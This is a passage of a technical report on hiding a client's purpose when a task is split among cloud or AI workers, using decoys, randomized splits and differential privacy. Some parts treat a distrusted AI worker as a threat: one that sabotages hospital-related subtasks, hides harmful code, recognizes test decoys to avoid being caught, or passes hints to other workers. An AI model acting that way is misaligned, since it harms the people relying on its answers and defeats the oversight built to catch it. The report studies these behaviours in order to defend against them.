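In the privacy setting, the GPU story only has to keep the cloud operator from learning about the hospitals. In the safety use, a distrusted AI worker may care about the fictional purpose too, and it might well have goals of its own for how processors are shared among AI training jobs. A duller story, or none, is probably safer.

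PriCon also assumes the cloud model helps honestly. PriCon runs the returned method on the client's machines, so a malicious worker could hide harmful code in it. A decomposer that distrusts the worker should run the method in isolation, or write its own program from the worker's description.

Converting the answer back gives the decomposer another chance to catch sabotage, but checking that the answer meets the original requirements isn't enough. In the ventilator example, giving all three ventilators to St Mary's stays within the stock and each hospital's request, yet it does more harm than the best division. The decomposer could also test the method on small problems that it can solve itself. A worker that can't tell which problems are tests would then risk being caught if it sabotaged any of them, although a method that works on small problems can still fail on large ones.

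## Mixing real subtasks with decoys

A client who wants to know what a particular drug does can ask about ten drugs, since it can't restate the question as one about an unrelated subject such as network routing. The other nine questions are *decoys*, sent so that the observer can't tell which question is real. The decomposer keeps the real answer and discards the rest. The worker sees the real subtask unaltered, so its answer should be as good as it would be without decoys. However, the decoys require extra calls, and the real subtask stays in the transcript for anyone who can pick it out.

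### What makes a decoy worth sending

Let $P$ be the set of prompts that the observer receives, and let $\pi(p)$ be how likely the observer thought prompt $p$ was as a real request before seeing the set. Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusionPrompt*, give the probability that $p$ is the real one as its share of the total:

$$\pi(p \mid P) = \frac{\pi(p)}{\sum_{p' \in P} \pi(p')}$$

The table applies this to one real subtask among nine decoys.

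| Likelihood of each decoy, compared with the real subtask | Probability that the real one is real |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 3.6% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| A tenth as likely | 53% |
| A hundredth as likely | 92% |

It would take 900 decoys of the least plausible kind to protect the real subtask as well as nine good ones do.

The plausibility of decoys depends on what the operator knows. Questions about bakeries and parcel depots may hide a question about ventilators, but not if the operator knows that the client is a health authority. An operator who keeps the transcript can also reassess the odds later. If news of an epidemic makes the ventilator question 20 times as likely as each of nine decoys to be the real one, its probability rises from 10% to 69%.

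Even with perfect decoys, the prompts still leak a lot about the purpose. Suppose the observer starts with 1,000 equally likely purposes, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. Seeing the real subtask alone would raise that to 100%, a leak of about 10 bits. Seeing it among nine perfect decoys would raise it to 10%, a leak of 6.6 bits. If all ten prompts share a topic, the observer also learns the topic with certainty.

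### Splitting the question before adding decoys

ConfusionPrompt runs three small language models on the client's machine. The first splits the prompt into subquestions. The second writes fakes for each subquestion by replacing its private details and keeping the sentence structure, so that "What are the responsibilities of software engineers?" becomes the same question about school teachers. The program filters out unsuitable fakes and generates more until it has enough. It then sends the real and fake subquestions to the cloud model and keeps only the answers to the real ones, which the third model combines into a final answer.

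Three parameters control the fakes:

- $\lambda$ is the greatest similarity in meaning allowed between a fake detail and the real one it replaces.
- $\mu$ is the largest share of prompts that may contain the true detail. With $\mu = 1/10$, each true detail needs at least nine alternatives.
- $\rho$ is the lowest fluency score that a fake may have, on a scale from 1 (incomprehensible) to 4 (perfect).

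The limit on $\mu$ must also hold for an observer who already knows some of the details, which is why splitting helps. Take the question "Does St Mary's have enough ventilators for its flu patients?", with the hospital, the equipment and the illness as private details. An observer who knows the hospital and the illness will ignore every prompt that gets either wrong. The prompts that remain must still name ten kinds of equipment. The same goes for any other pair of known details, so the set needs every combination, or $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ prompts. With $k$ private details, an unsplit prompt needs at least $(1/\mu)^k$. If the decomposer splits it into $l$ subquestions, with $k_j$ details in the $j$th, the number is

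$$n \ge \sum_{j=1}^{l} \left(\frac{1}{\mu}\right)^{k_j}$$

In the ideal case, each subquestion has one private detail, and $10 + 10 + 10 = 30$ prompts are enough. Real questions don't always split this way. The question about St Mary's might become "How many patients does St Mary's treat?" and "What share of flu patients need a ventilator?" The second still has two private details, so the total is $10 + 100 = 110$ prompts.

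Mai and colleagues tested the system on multi-step questions. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, GPT-4o answered 79% correctly when asked directly and 73% through ConfusionPrompt. On MuSiQue, which asks for short factual answers, exact matches fell only from 56% to 54%, while Llama 2 7B alone got 32%. The losses probably come from splitting the questions and recombining the answers, because the decoys don't change what the worker reads. Splitting cut the cost by a factor of 3.3 at $\mu = 1/10$ and 18.2 at $\mu = 1/50$. The cost still grows at least in proportion to $1/\mu$, so Mai and colleagues recommend the method for clients that can afford it, such as banks and hospitals.

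Mai and colleagues also trained two models, BART-large and Qwen3.5-4B, to pick out the real prompt. The models' success rate was close to chance when every fake had to be perfectly fluent. Both models are small, and the researchers accept that a better attacker might do better. Fluency is also a weak test of plausibility, since "How many ventilators does the bakery need?" is fluent but implausible. The researchers' proof that an observer can't beat odds of one in ten applies only to an observer who ignores what the prompts mean.

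The similarity rule may even help the observer, because it limits how similar each fake can be to the real prompt but not how similar the fakes can be to each other. If two prompts in the set are more alike than $\lambda$ allows, neither can be the real one, so an observer who knows the rule can rule out both. A decomposer should therefore apply the limit to every pair.

More convincing decoys require a more capable generator. ConfusionPrompt's local generator averaged about 3.4 to 3.5 for fluency, while GPT-4o averaged above 3.9 when it filled the gaps in a sentence whose private details had been masked. For the safety use, the distrusted worker shouldn't fill the gaps, because it might recognize the details it had invented if it later received them.

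### Newer ways to build the fakes

*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) puts the real detail and a decoy in the same message. Suppose a user asks for a good therapist nearby. A local model replaces "therapist" with a blank and lists two ways to fill it, "therapist" and "dentist". The message asks the chatbot to answer each version in full under its own heading. A simple program then keeps the answer about therapists. This program recovered the right answer 97.6% of the time.

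They compared this with three ways of removing or changing details, on 2,182 real chatbot requests. GPT-4.1 served as the chatbot and profiled the user by advertising category. The privacy score measures how far the profile moved from the one GPT-4.1 drew from the original request, and the utility score measures how much of the original answer was preserved. Adding decoys scored 0.77 for privacy and 0.76 for utility, against 0.59 and 0.63 for deleting the details. Sending the request unchanged scored 0.21 and 0.90. The full system, which selects a treatment for each detail, chose a decoy for 85% of them. The system added a median of 11.6 seconds to each request.

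The privacy score is lenient on decoys, because a profile that lists both therapists and dentists counts as partly hidden. GPT-4.1 never had to say which interest was real, and with one decoy, a random guess would be right half the time. An observer who had read the template that Yang and Iqbal print might not need to guess, since the real value there is option A. A decomposer can shuffle the options and record their order, but any worker that receives both versions in one message can still see that one may be fake.

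*GS-Chaff* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the real request and the fakes resemble each other by rewriting the real request as well as writing fakes to match. A request that names a hospital stands out among fakes that say "a large business", however plausible each fake is by itself. A small local model therefore sets how vague the request should be and how many prompts to send, up to ten. It rewrites the real request to that level of detail, writes fakes with the same detail and style, and shuffles them together. The client's computer stores only the position of the real one.

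To test this, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo examined each batch of legal questions, knowing that exactly one was real, and a third agent settled disagreements. They found the real question 22.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for random guessing. A separate classifier that used only prompt length and response time reached 24.6%. With GPT-4o, accuracy on the legal questions barely changed, from 85.0% when they were asked directly to 84.5% with decoys.

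This is the best published evidence that an informed observer can fail to spot the real request, but it has problems. GPT-4 Turbo is far weaker than current models. The batches averaged about five prompts, so the observer was still right more than one time in five. Some of the other figures can't be right. Zhou and colleagues define protection as the share of batches in which the observer picks the wrong prompt, yet they report about 60% protection for a version that sends no fakes, where the observer has only one prompt to choose from and should almost never be wrong.

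### What happened to decoys in web search

People have tried decoys against search engines since 2006, when the Firefox extension TrackMeNot appeared. It sends made-up searches in the background, about ten an hour by default. It starts with phrases from news feeds and lists of popular searches, then gradually replaces them with phrases from the pages the search engine returns. It sometimes sends a burst of related searches, as people do, and clicks on some of the results.

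In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could filter out TrackMeNot's fake searches. They took 60 people from three months of search logs released by AOL and ran TrackMeNot as if each person had used it in the third month. They trained standard machine learning classifiers on the first two months, which represented the history a search engine would already have. The classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches on average and mistook 0.02% of the fakes for real ones.

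The second number matters most. If someone makes 100 real searches in a month while TrackMeNot sends 7,200 fakes, a search engine with those rates would label about 49 of the real searches and one or two of the fakes as real. It would then have a sample of the person's interests with almost no fakes in it. The classifiers found every real search for some users and fewer than 10% for others.

A search engine can also separate real searches from decoys without any history. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) noticed that a person's searches within a day tend to be related, while TrackMeNot picks its decoy searches at random. They grouped all the searches by meaning and labeled the largest group as real.

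| Searches in the set | Share of the labeled searches that were real | Share of all real searches found |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100% | 14.7% |
| 131 | 100% | 25.0% |
| 305 | 86.7% | 18.8% |
| 600 | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The groups were small, with only five and ten searches in the two perfect cases. The method failed on the largest set because TrackMeNot takes several phrases from each source, so the fake searches formed groups of their own over several days. Al-Rfou and colleagues concluded that consecutive fakes should be related, so that they form such groups within hours.

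Both attacks used tools much cruder than a modern language model. TrackMeNot's fakes were also crude, so the results are less informative about well-written decoys today. But the attacks exposed two weaknesses that don't depend on how well each fake is written: the attacker knew the user's history, and the fakes were unconnected to one another.

TrackMeNot could also send decoy searches about topics the user had never thought of, such as bombings or drug use, which might cause trouble for the user. A decomposer that invents sensitive-looking subtasks faces the same risk, since a worker may refuse them or a provider may suspend the account.

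### Decoys for a job with many subtasks

The subtasks of a real job fit together. The health authority might ask how to rank hospitals by urgency, how fast flu spreads and how to divide a stock of ventilators. If the decomposer writes nine decoys for each question separately, there are $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ ways to choose one prompt from each set, but perhaps only one combination makes sense as a job. An observer who finds it has identified all three real questions, even though each was well hidden among its own decoys.

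ConfusionPrompt generates its fakes one subquestion at a time, so it may be vulnerable to this, especially when the subquestions depend on one another. For example, finding the capital of the county that contains Pine Springs takes two subquestions, one to identify the county and one to find that county's capital. The second real subquestion contains the answer to the first, so the fakes need to form matching chains.

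The remedy is to invent whole decoy jobs and split each one the same way as the real job. PromptPET does this on a small scale. When a request has several details to hide, it generates the fake values together so that they describe one believable person. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) describes an older proposal by Wang and Ravishankar, in which fake web searches copy the mix of themes in the real ones. Wang and Ravishankar concluded that this kind of method cannot be completely secure, because that would require fakes that nobody could tell from real searches.

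Decoy jobs have to continue for as long as the real one does. If the worker's first plan fails and the decomposer asks a follow-up question about only one of the ten jobs, it reveals which job is real. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) deals with observers who see which websites an AI research agent visits. In its defense, the agent also gets a decoy question on a related topic, such as Italian cuisine alongside Swahili food, and researches both questions in full. A language model scored how well the observer reconstructed the real question, and that score fell by 0.23 with one decoy per question.

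Real subtasks also stand out when they repeat. Suppose the authority asks about ventilators twice, and each time the decomposer picks nine new decoys at random from 999 possible topics. There is a 92% chance that ventilators will be the only topic in both batches. Sending the same nine decoy topics every time avoids this, but the decomposer then has to maintain nine imaginary clients. Zhou and colleagues leave attacks across many requests to future work, as do Yang and Iqbal. Such attacks matter less when the observer is a worker that keeps no memory.

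In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 20 decoys took roughly 20 times as many tokens as a direct request.

### Decoys that test the worker

Hiding the real subtask among decoys protects much less against a distrusted worker than against a curious operator. An operator has to know which prompt is real to profit from a secret. A worker trying to harm hospitals doesn't need to know, because it can give a bad answer to every question about hospitals. If nobody reads the answers to the decoys, the worker risks nothing by answering those badly too.

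That changes if the decomposer already knows the right answers to some of the decoys and checks them. Let $q$ be the share of such tests among the subtasks that the worker would want to sabotage. If it can't recognize the tests, the chance that it sabotages $k$ subtasks without hitting one is about

$$(1 - q)^k$$

If one in ten such subtasks is a test, a worker that sabotages 22 of them has a 90% chance of hitting at least one test, while a worker that needs to sabotage only one has a 10% chance. If the worker can recognize nine in ten tests and answers those properly, its chance of hitting a test while sabotaging 22 subtasks falls from 90% to 22%.

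Decoys that hide a purpose need to cover many subjects to confuse an operator, but these tests need to cover the subject a worker might target. A worker that targets hospitals has no reason to misbehave on a subtask about a parcel depot, so the test has to be about a hospital. The decomposer can make tests from old subtasks that trusted people have already checked, by changing the names and numbers and recalculating the answers. A wrong answer doesn't prove sabotage, because honest workers make mistakes too, so the decomposer has to compare the error rate on tests that look important with the rate on tests of similar difficulty that look routine. Blind quantum computing uses a related check, in which the client hides trap computations with known results among the real ones.

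Crime laboratories mix decoys with real casework to test their analysts. In a *blind proficiency test*, quality staff submit a fake case with a known answer through the normal channels, and the analyst handles it as casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center reported that it submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Its analysts completed 901 and recognized 51 of those as tests, or about 6%. Some analysts may have suspected a test without saying so.

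The Houston result shows that an organization can hide such tests from experienced staff for years by copying the paperwork and packaging of real cases. Language models will probably be harder to fool, given how well they recognized tests in Needham and colleagues' experiments, though most of those tests came from public benchmarks that weren't designed to pass as real work. A decomposer can make its tests harder to distinguish from its real subtasks by putting both in the same standard form, and it should measure how often a strong model can tell them apart before relying on the tests.

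## Randomizing the split and bounding what many subtasks reveal

Even when subtasks are edited and disguised, an observer can learn from how the decomposer hands them out. If the health authority always lists its most urgent hospital first, or sends 30 subtasks one hour after the news reports an outbreak, rewording the subtasks won't hide those clues. Randomizing the order and timing can remove them, but even small leaks add up over the dozens of subtasks a job may have.

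### What a decomposer can randomize

The decomposer can vary where it cuts the task, assign the pieces to workers at random, and shuffle their order. It can send the pieces at random times, or in a batch at the same hour every day, if the job can wait. It can also vary details that don't affect the answer, such as the units or the order of the sites. Christiano wanted workers to behave partly at random for a similar reason, so that an attacker couldn't plan around them.

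Where a task is split has the largest effect on what each worker learns. Suppose twelve hospitals each send the authority a report on their wards and a request for ventilators. The authority has to judge how urgent each request is and divide 60 ventilators among the hospitals. The table shows two ways to split the job.

| Split | Piece | What the worker learns |
|---|---|---|
| By hospital | One hospital's report, to rate for urgency (12 workers) | A hospital needs ventilators |
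| By hospital | Twelve requests with ratings, to divide 60 units | Someone is rationing something |
| By type of information | Twelve ward reports, to rank by urgency | Someone is comparing hospitals, probably in an emergency |
| By type of information | Twelve numbers, to add up | Almost nothing |
| By type of information | Twelve requests with ranks, to divide 60 units | Someone is rationing something |

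Splitting by hospital shows the context to twelve workers, none of whom can see that the hospitals are competing. Splitting by type of information instead shows the context to only one worker, but that worker learns more than any of the twelve.

Choosing between the splits at random doesn't by itself hide more, on average, than always using the less revealing one, because a worker can usually tell from its piece which split the decomposer used. Randomizing helps when the choice would otherwise depend on the purpose, as it does when only hospitals list their most urgent site first. It also helps when workers could otherwise pick their own pieces and a bad worker could take one that gives the purpose away. If the decomposer instead assigns that piece by lot among ten workers, the bad worker has a one in ten chance of getting it.

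### Splitting jobs among crowd workers

Some crowdsourcing companies, which pay many people online to do small jobs, split documents to keep the contents confidential. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019) patented a way to do this with handwritten forms in *Electronically shredding a document*. A hospital's computer scans a patient's form and cuts the image into pieces, such as the name and the previous diagnosis. Software tries to read each piece. If the result has a low confidence score, a person who sees only that piece types out the text. The hospital keeps a private map of where each piece came from and uses it to put the text into its database. One reader may learn that somebody is called John Doe and another that somebody has cancer, but neither learns that John Doe has cancer. A related patent filing, *Systems and Methods for Securely Processing Form Data*, adds a step that mixes pieces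 from many forms before sending them out.

This hides the connection between a name and a diagnosis but not the purpose, because anyone who reads 500 diagnoses in a row knows that the job is digitizing medical records. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) comes closer to hiding the purpose. To protect a company's intellectual property, it recommends splitting an application into pieces that each reveal very little about the whole, and giving different pieces to different people.

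How the company assigns the pieces also affects how much they reveal. In *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks*, Celis, Reddy and colleagues (2016) defined functions that measure how much private information an assignment leaks, then designed assignment methods for three arrangements. By their measure, nothing leaks when the company assigns the pieces itself. When workers choose their own, the method can only limit the leakage. In a compromise called Tug of War, the leakage doesn't grow with the number of tasks, even when workers collude.

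Splitting fails if enough workers pool their pieces. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, point out that the harm can grow faster than the number of pieces pooled. They cite an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States, though each alone reveals little about who someone is.

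They also tested how easily an outsider could collect the pieces. They posted a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk that sent workers to a second task, which appeared to come from a different client, and asked them to report back. In all, 1,140 people took part. When workers only had to report that they had finished, 73.8% did so. When they had to copy the details of a credit card, 62.1% did so if the card was obviously fake and 32.8% if it looked real. An attacker could therefore gather many of the pieces by paying a few cents for each.

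Some workers also know one another. In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Vaughan describes a survey in which more than 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers reported whom they communicated with. Many seemed to be independent, but the rest formed a substantial network. *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) proposes estimating from workers' answers which pairs are likely to collude, and considering this when assigning sensitive tasks.

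If every AI worker is a copy of one model on one company's servers, all the pieces end up in the same logs, and the cloud operator can combine them without anyone colluding. Using several companies helps only if they don't share what they see, which is a common assumption in cryptography. A distrusted worker is easier to isolate than a distrusted operator, because the decomposer can start each copy without memory or shared files. But one worker's answer often goes into the next worker's subtask, so a worker could use its answer to pass on a hint. The decomposer can make this harder by putting answers into a standard form before forwarding them.

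Randomly reassigning the pieces every time a job is repeated can make colluding workers more likely to learn its purpose. Suppose two pieces together reveal the purpose, two of the ten workers collude, and the decomposer assigns each piece independently at random. The colluders get both pieces 4% of the time. If the authority repeats the job on 100 days and reassigns the pieces each day, there is a 98% chance that the colluders get both on at least one day. If it keeps the first day's assignment, the chance stays at 4%.

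### How leaks combine

Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the purpose, has a *chain rule* that shows how leaks combine. If $S$ is the purpose and $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ are the subtasks an observer sees, then

$$I(S;Y_1,\dots,Y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(S;Y_i \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how much a subtask reveals to someone who has already seen the earlier ones. A second mention of a hospital ward may add nothing. But a subtask can also reveal more in combination with others than it does alone. Suppose the decomposer randomly assigns the code names "red" and "blue" to hospitals and warehouses. One worker sees that the client is red, and another sees that red means hospital. Neither worker can tell what the client is alone, but they can if they combine what they saw.

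If the subtasks are related only through the purpose, together they can't leak more about it than the sum of what each leaks alone. Fifty subtasks that leak 0.1 bits each could then leak at most 5 bits, which is still enough to pick out one of 32 equally likely purposes. The subtasks of a real job usually have more in common than the purpose, so this limit may not hold.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured what an attacker can learn by combining individually harmless answers. The researchers built 119 scenarios in which several AI agents each hold one table, such as customers' names or their purchases. In one example, the tables together show that a man with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests he is worried about his heart. Qwen3-32B, acting as the attacker, questioned the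 agents one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan for what to ask, to test the agents' defenses rather than the attacker's planning.

The agents could refuse to answer, but they also received harmless questions that required combining tables, so refusing everything would have made them useless. In the table, the first number is the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker completely failed, and the second is the share of harmless cases in which the questioner got the right answer.

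| What the agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about each question alone | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Checked their own past questions and a list of sensitive combinations | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Shared their records and voted, with one vote enough to refuse | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

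Showing the models past questions helped GPT-5 a lot but did little for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimating what the questioner knew stopped most attacks, but with those two models it also blocked many harmless requests. Sharing records stopped nearly as many attacks and blocked fewer harmless requests.

Unlike these agents, a decomposer sends out questions rather than answering them, but it already has the complete record that they had to assemble. Before sending each subtask, it can have a trusted model estimate what an observer would know from that subtask combined with everything the observer has already seen. If the observer would know too much, the decomposer can rewrite the subtask or do it itself. The attacker in this experiment was much weaker than current models, so the defenses would probably stop fewer attacks today.

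Leaks can also travel along a chain of agents in which each passes its output to the next. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, considered $N$ agents that each hold a secret. If agent $i$'s output reveals at most $\epsilon_i$ about its own secret, they show that the amount the final output reveals about all the secrets together is at most

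$$\epsilon_N + 2\,\epsilon_{N-1} + 4\,\epsilon_{N-2} + \cdots + 2^{N-1}\epsilon_1$$

With five agents and the same limit for each, the formula gives an upper bound on total leakage of 31 times that limit, and the first agent accounts for about half of it. This bound is often higher than necessary, though Asif and Amiri take it to mean that leakage grows exponentially along the chain. If the secrets are independent and each agent's other inputs are unrelated to anything earlier in the chain, the chain rule gives an upper bound of five times the per-agent limit.

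Their measurements also look more like steady growth. On medical exam questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70, 0.90 and 1.05 with three, four and five. Leakage roughly doubled, while the formula's ceiling rose about tenfold. Training the agents with a penalty for leakage cut leakage with five agents to 0.14, but success on harmless requests fell from 87% to 81%. A decomposer usually can't retrain a worker it distrusts, but it could train its own local model this way to write the subtasks.

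### A limit that holds for any observer

All of these measurements depend on the observer that the researchers tested. *Differential privacy* instead limits what any observer can learn, however capable it is. Let $M$ be the random process that turns a purpose $s$ into the text $y$ that the decomposer sends. The process is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for every text $y$ and every two possible purposes $s$ and $s'$,

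$$\Pr[M(s)=y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(s')=y]$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the *privacy budget*. No text can be more than $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely under one purpose as under another. By Bayes' rule, seeing the text multiplies the odds between two purposes by exactly this ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr[s \mid y]}{\Pr[s' \mid y]} = \frac{\Pr[s]}{\Pr[s']} \cdot \frac{\Pr[M(s)=y]}{\Pr[M(s')=y]} \le e^{\epsilon}\,\frac{\Pr[s]}{\Pr[s']}$$

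The simplest process of this kind is *randomized response*, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Suppose a job is either an emergency or routine. The decomposer can ask for a fast method, which suits an emergency, or a thorough one, which suits routine work. It asks for the suitable method with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. A request for the fast method is then $p/(1-p)$ times as likely in an emergency as in routine work. Setting this ratio equal to $e^{\epsilon}$ gives

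$$p = \frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, $p$ is 52.5%, so the decomposer requests the less suitable method almost half the time. With only two possible secrets, no process with the same budget can reveal more than this one, because any such process is equivalent to randomized response followed by steps that don't depend on the secret. *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) restates this equivalence.

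Randomized response is useful only when the job can still succeed with the less suitable option. If the job requires the fast method, a decomposer that sends the other request gets an unusable answer. It could instead send both requests every time, in random order, and ignore one of the answers. As long as the two requests are the same whatever the purpose, they don't reveal which answer the decomposer uses. This takes an extra call but uses none of the privacy budget.

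### What fifty subtasks can reveal

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a job is an emergency. A subtask with a budget of 0.1 can multiply the odds by at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, which raises the chance to at most about 1.1%.

If the decomposer makes a new random choice for each subtask, the ratios multiply, so the budgets add. Fifty subtasks at 0.1 each have a total budget of 5. They can multiply the odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and raise the 1% suspicion to 60%.

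That would happen only if all fifty random choices pointed toward an emergency. With randomized response at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance of this is about one in 100 trillion, even if the job really is an emergency. Usually the true and false hints mostly cancel out, and the suspicion rises to about 1.3%. *Advanced composition* takes advantage of this. It gives a lower total budget $\epsilon'$ in exchange for a small probability $\delta$ that the leakage exceeds it. For $k$ subtasks,

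$$\epsilon' = \epsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\epsilon\,(e^{\epsilon}-1)$$

With $k = 50$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the first part is 3.39 and the second is 0.53, so the total is about 3.9 instead of 5. The table shows how high a 1% suspicion could rise under each rule. The suspicion has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the advanced limit.

| Subtasks | Basic total budget | Highest suspicion | Advanced total budget | Highest suspicion |
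|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% | No gain | – |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% | No gain | – |
| 50 | 5 | 60% | 3.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.6% | 5.9 | 78% |

At these settings, advanced composition gives a tighter limit only for 29 or more subtasks. Even then, a strong guarantee over a long job requires an extremely small budget for each subtask, which makes the decomposer's choices almost completely random.

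A client can get a stronger guarantee by mixing its messages with those of other clients. In the *shuffle model* that Su and colleagues study, each person randomizes a message, and a trusted program shuffles everyone's messages before the observer sees them. With enough people, the effective privacy budget is far smaller than the one each person used. Apple and Google used this method to collect statistics from their exposure notification system. A decomposer that serves many clients could also shuffle their subtasks. Shuffling helps much less when one client sends fifty subtasks that all reflect the same secret.

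### Why a language model can't supply the guarantee

To calculate a privacy budget, the decomposer has to know how likely each text is under every possible purpose. This is easy when the decomposer draws from ten fixed templates. When a language model writes the subtasks, a decomposer that runs the model itself can calculate the probability of one text for one description of the job, but the guarantee has to cover every text the model might have written and every purpose the job might have had.

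A single rare word can undermine the bound. Suppose the model writes "ventilator" in one of every 1,000 hospital subtasks and one of every billion warehouse subtasks. The word is then a million times as likely for a hospital, so the budget must be at least 13.8. If the model would never use the word for a warehouse, no finite budget is large enough. Testing 10,000 sample subtasks can't rule out this problem, because the sample is far too small to measure how often a one-in-a-billion word appears.

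The decomposer can solve this by choosing from a fixed public list. The *exponential mechanism* gives each option $y$ a score $q(s,y)$ between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the secret $s$, then picks an option with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\, q(s,y)\right)$$

The program can pick any option on the list whatever the secret is, so the ratio always has a limit. With ten options, one perfect and nine useless, the program picks the perfect one 10.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1, 15% at a budget of 1 and 94% at a budget of 10. At budgets low enough to give strong protection, it does little better than picking at random.

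*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the personal profiles that AI assistants attach to requests. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld, and the program replaces each withheld fact with a category from a public list, such as a standard occupation group. In one example, it replaced internships in European cultural projects with "clerical support workers". It also replaced the shared job title "cultural project manager" with "managers", because the exact title would have hinted at the internships.

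Their main method kept 89% of the facts that users had agreed to share. Private methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% when they disclosed equally little. But the tests used budgets from 2 to 8,192, and a budget of 64 already allows the odds to change by a factor of about $6 \times 10^{27}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. At budgets this large, the mathematics does not guarantee the privacy measured in the tests.

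The guarantee also does not cover anything the observer can infer from the user's instruction, which the method treats as public. This is a serious gap for a decomposer because the instruction often reveals the purpose. To use the method, the decomposer would have to choose the instruction itself from a fixed list of subtasks.

### Differential privacy for text

*Metric differential privacy* relaxes the guarantee so that it can apply to ordinary words and numbers. It lets the limit depend on the distance $d(x,x')$ between two inputs, so that similar inputs are hard to tell apart but very different ones may not be:

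$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\epsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

A program can randomize text by replacing each word with one drawn from a fixed vocabulary, favoring words with similar meanings. Because the vocabulary is fixed, the program can calculate the probability of every substitution. Favoring similar meanings produces substitutes that make more sense than words drawn without regard to meaning.

The protection is weaker for words that are further apart, and those large differences often reveal the purpose. Suppose "hospital" is at distance 0.5 from "clinic" and 6 from "warehouse", and the budget is 1. Seeing the substitute can multiply the odds between "hospital" and "clinic" by at most 1.6, but the odds between "hospital" and "warehouse" by up to 403. The observer may not learn which kind of medical site the client is, but it can probably tell that the client isn't a warehouse. The leakage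 also adds up over all the words that differ. A smaller budget hides more but makes the substitutes less accurate, and a worker that reads "borrow" instead of "divide" will solve the wrong problem.

Small programming choices can also break the guarantee. Preempt is a tool that adds this kind of noise to sums of money in prompts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* that its released code chooses a range based on the size of the secret amount, then picks a random number from it. The code can replace 99 with 2 but never 100 with 2, so anyone who sees a 2 can rule out 100. Using the same range for every amount would fix this.

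### Using a new disguise each time or keeping the old one

A decomposer that asks about the same secret repeatedly can disguise it differently each time or reuse one disguise. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that using a new disguise each time can leak much more than reusing one, although it seems safer.

They studied small businesses that ask a cloud model about prices and costs. Real costs aren't public, so they invented firms based on industry statistics. Sixty firms each asked 16 questions about the same product, and each question's disguise used new random numbers. The attacker knew how each disguise worked, what prices and margins were typical in the industry, and which questions came from the same firm. It tried to estimate the product's unit cost to within 10%, or its profit margin (the share of the price left after that cost) to within 5 percentage points. Guessing from the industry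 statistics alone succeeded 15% of the time for costs and 20% for margins.

| Disguise | Secret | Correct after 1 question | Correct after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all amounts by one secret number | Cost | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Multiply each amount by its own secret number | Cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Replace numbers with others in the same order | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Add noise with Preempt, budget 2 | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

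Most of these disguises would have seemed to work well if tested on only a single question. The exception was multiplying everything by the same number, which revealed every margin immediately because it doesn't change the ratio of cost to price.

To compare new and reused disguises fairly, Li, Zhao and colleagues used an attacker that could combine all the numbers shown under one disguise. They tested it on the disguise that keeps numbers in order. With a new disguise each time, the attacker's success on margins rose from 23.9% to 53.9% over the 16 questions. With one reused disguise, it rose only to 24.4%. A more exact attacker reached 30.0% against the reused disguise, still far below the 53.9% for new disguises.

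Using a new disguise for each question leaks more than reusing one, because each new disguise gives the observer another independent measurement of the same secret. Suppose a price is 100 and the decomposer multiplies it by a random number between 0.1 and 10. If the observer first sees 30, it knows that the price is between 3 and 300. If it then sees 700, it knows that the price is also between 70 and 7,000. Together, the two ranges put the price between 70 and 300. After 16 questions, the highest possible price is typically less than twice the lowest. If the decomposer had reused the first multiplier, the observer would have seen 30 every time and learned nothing new.

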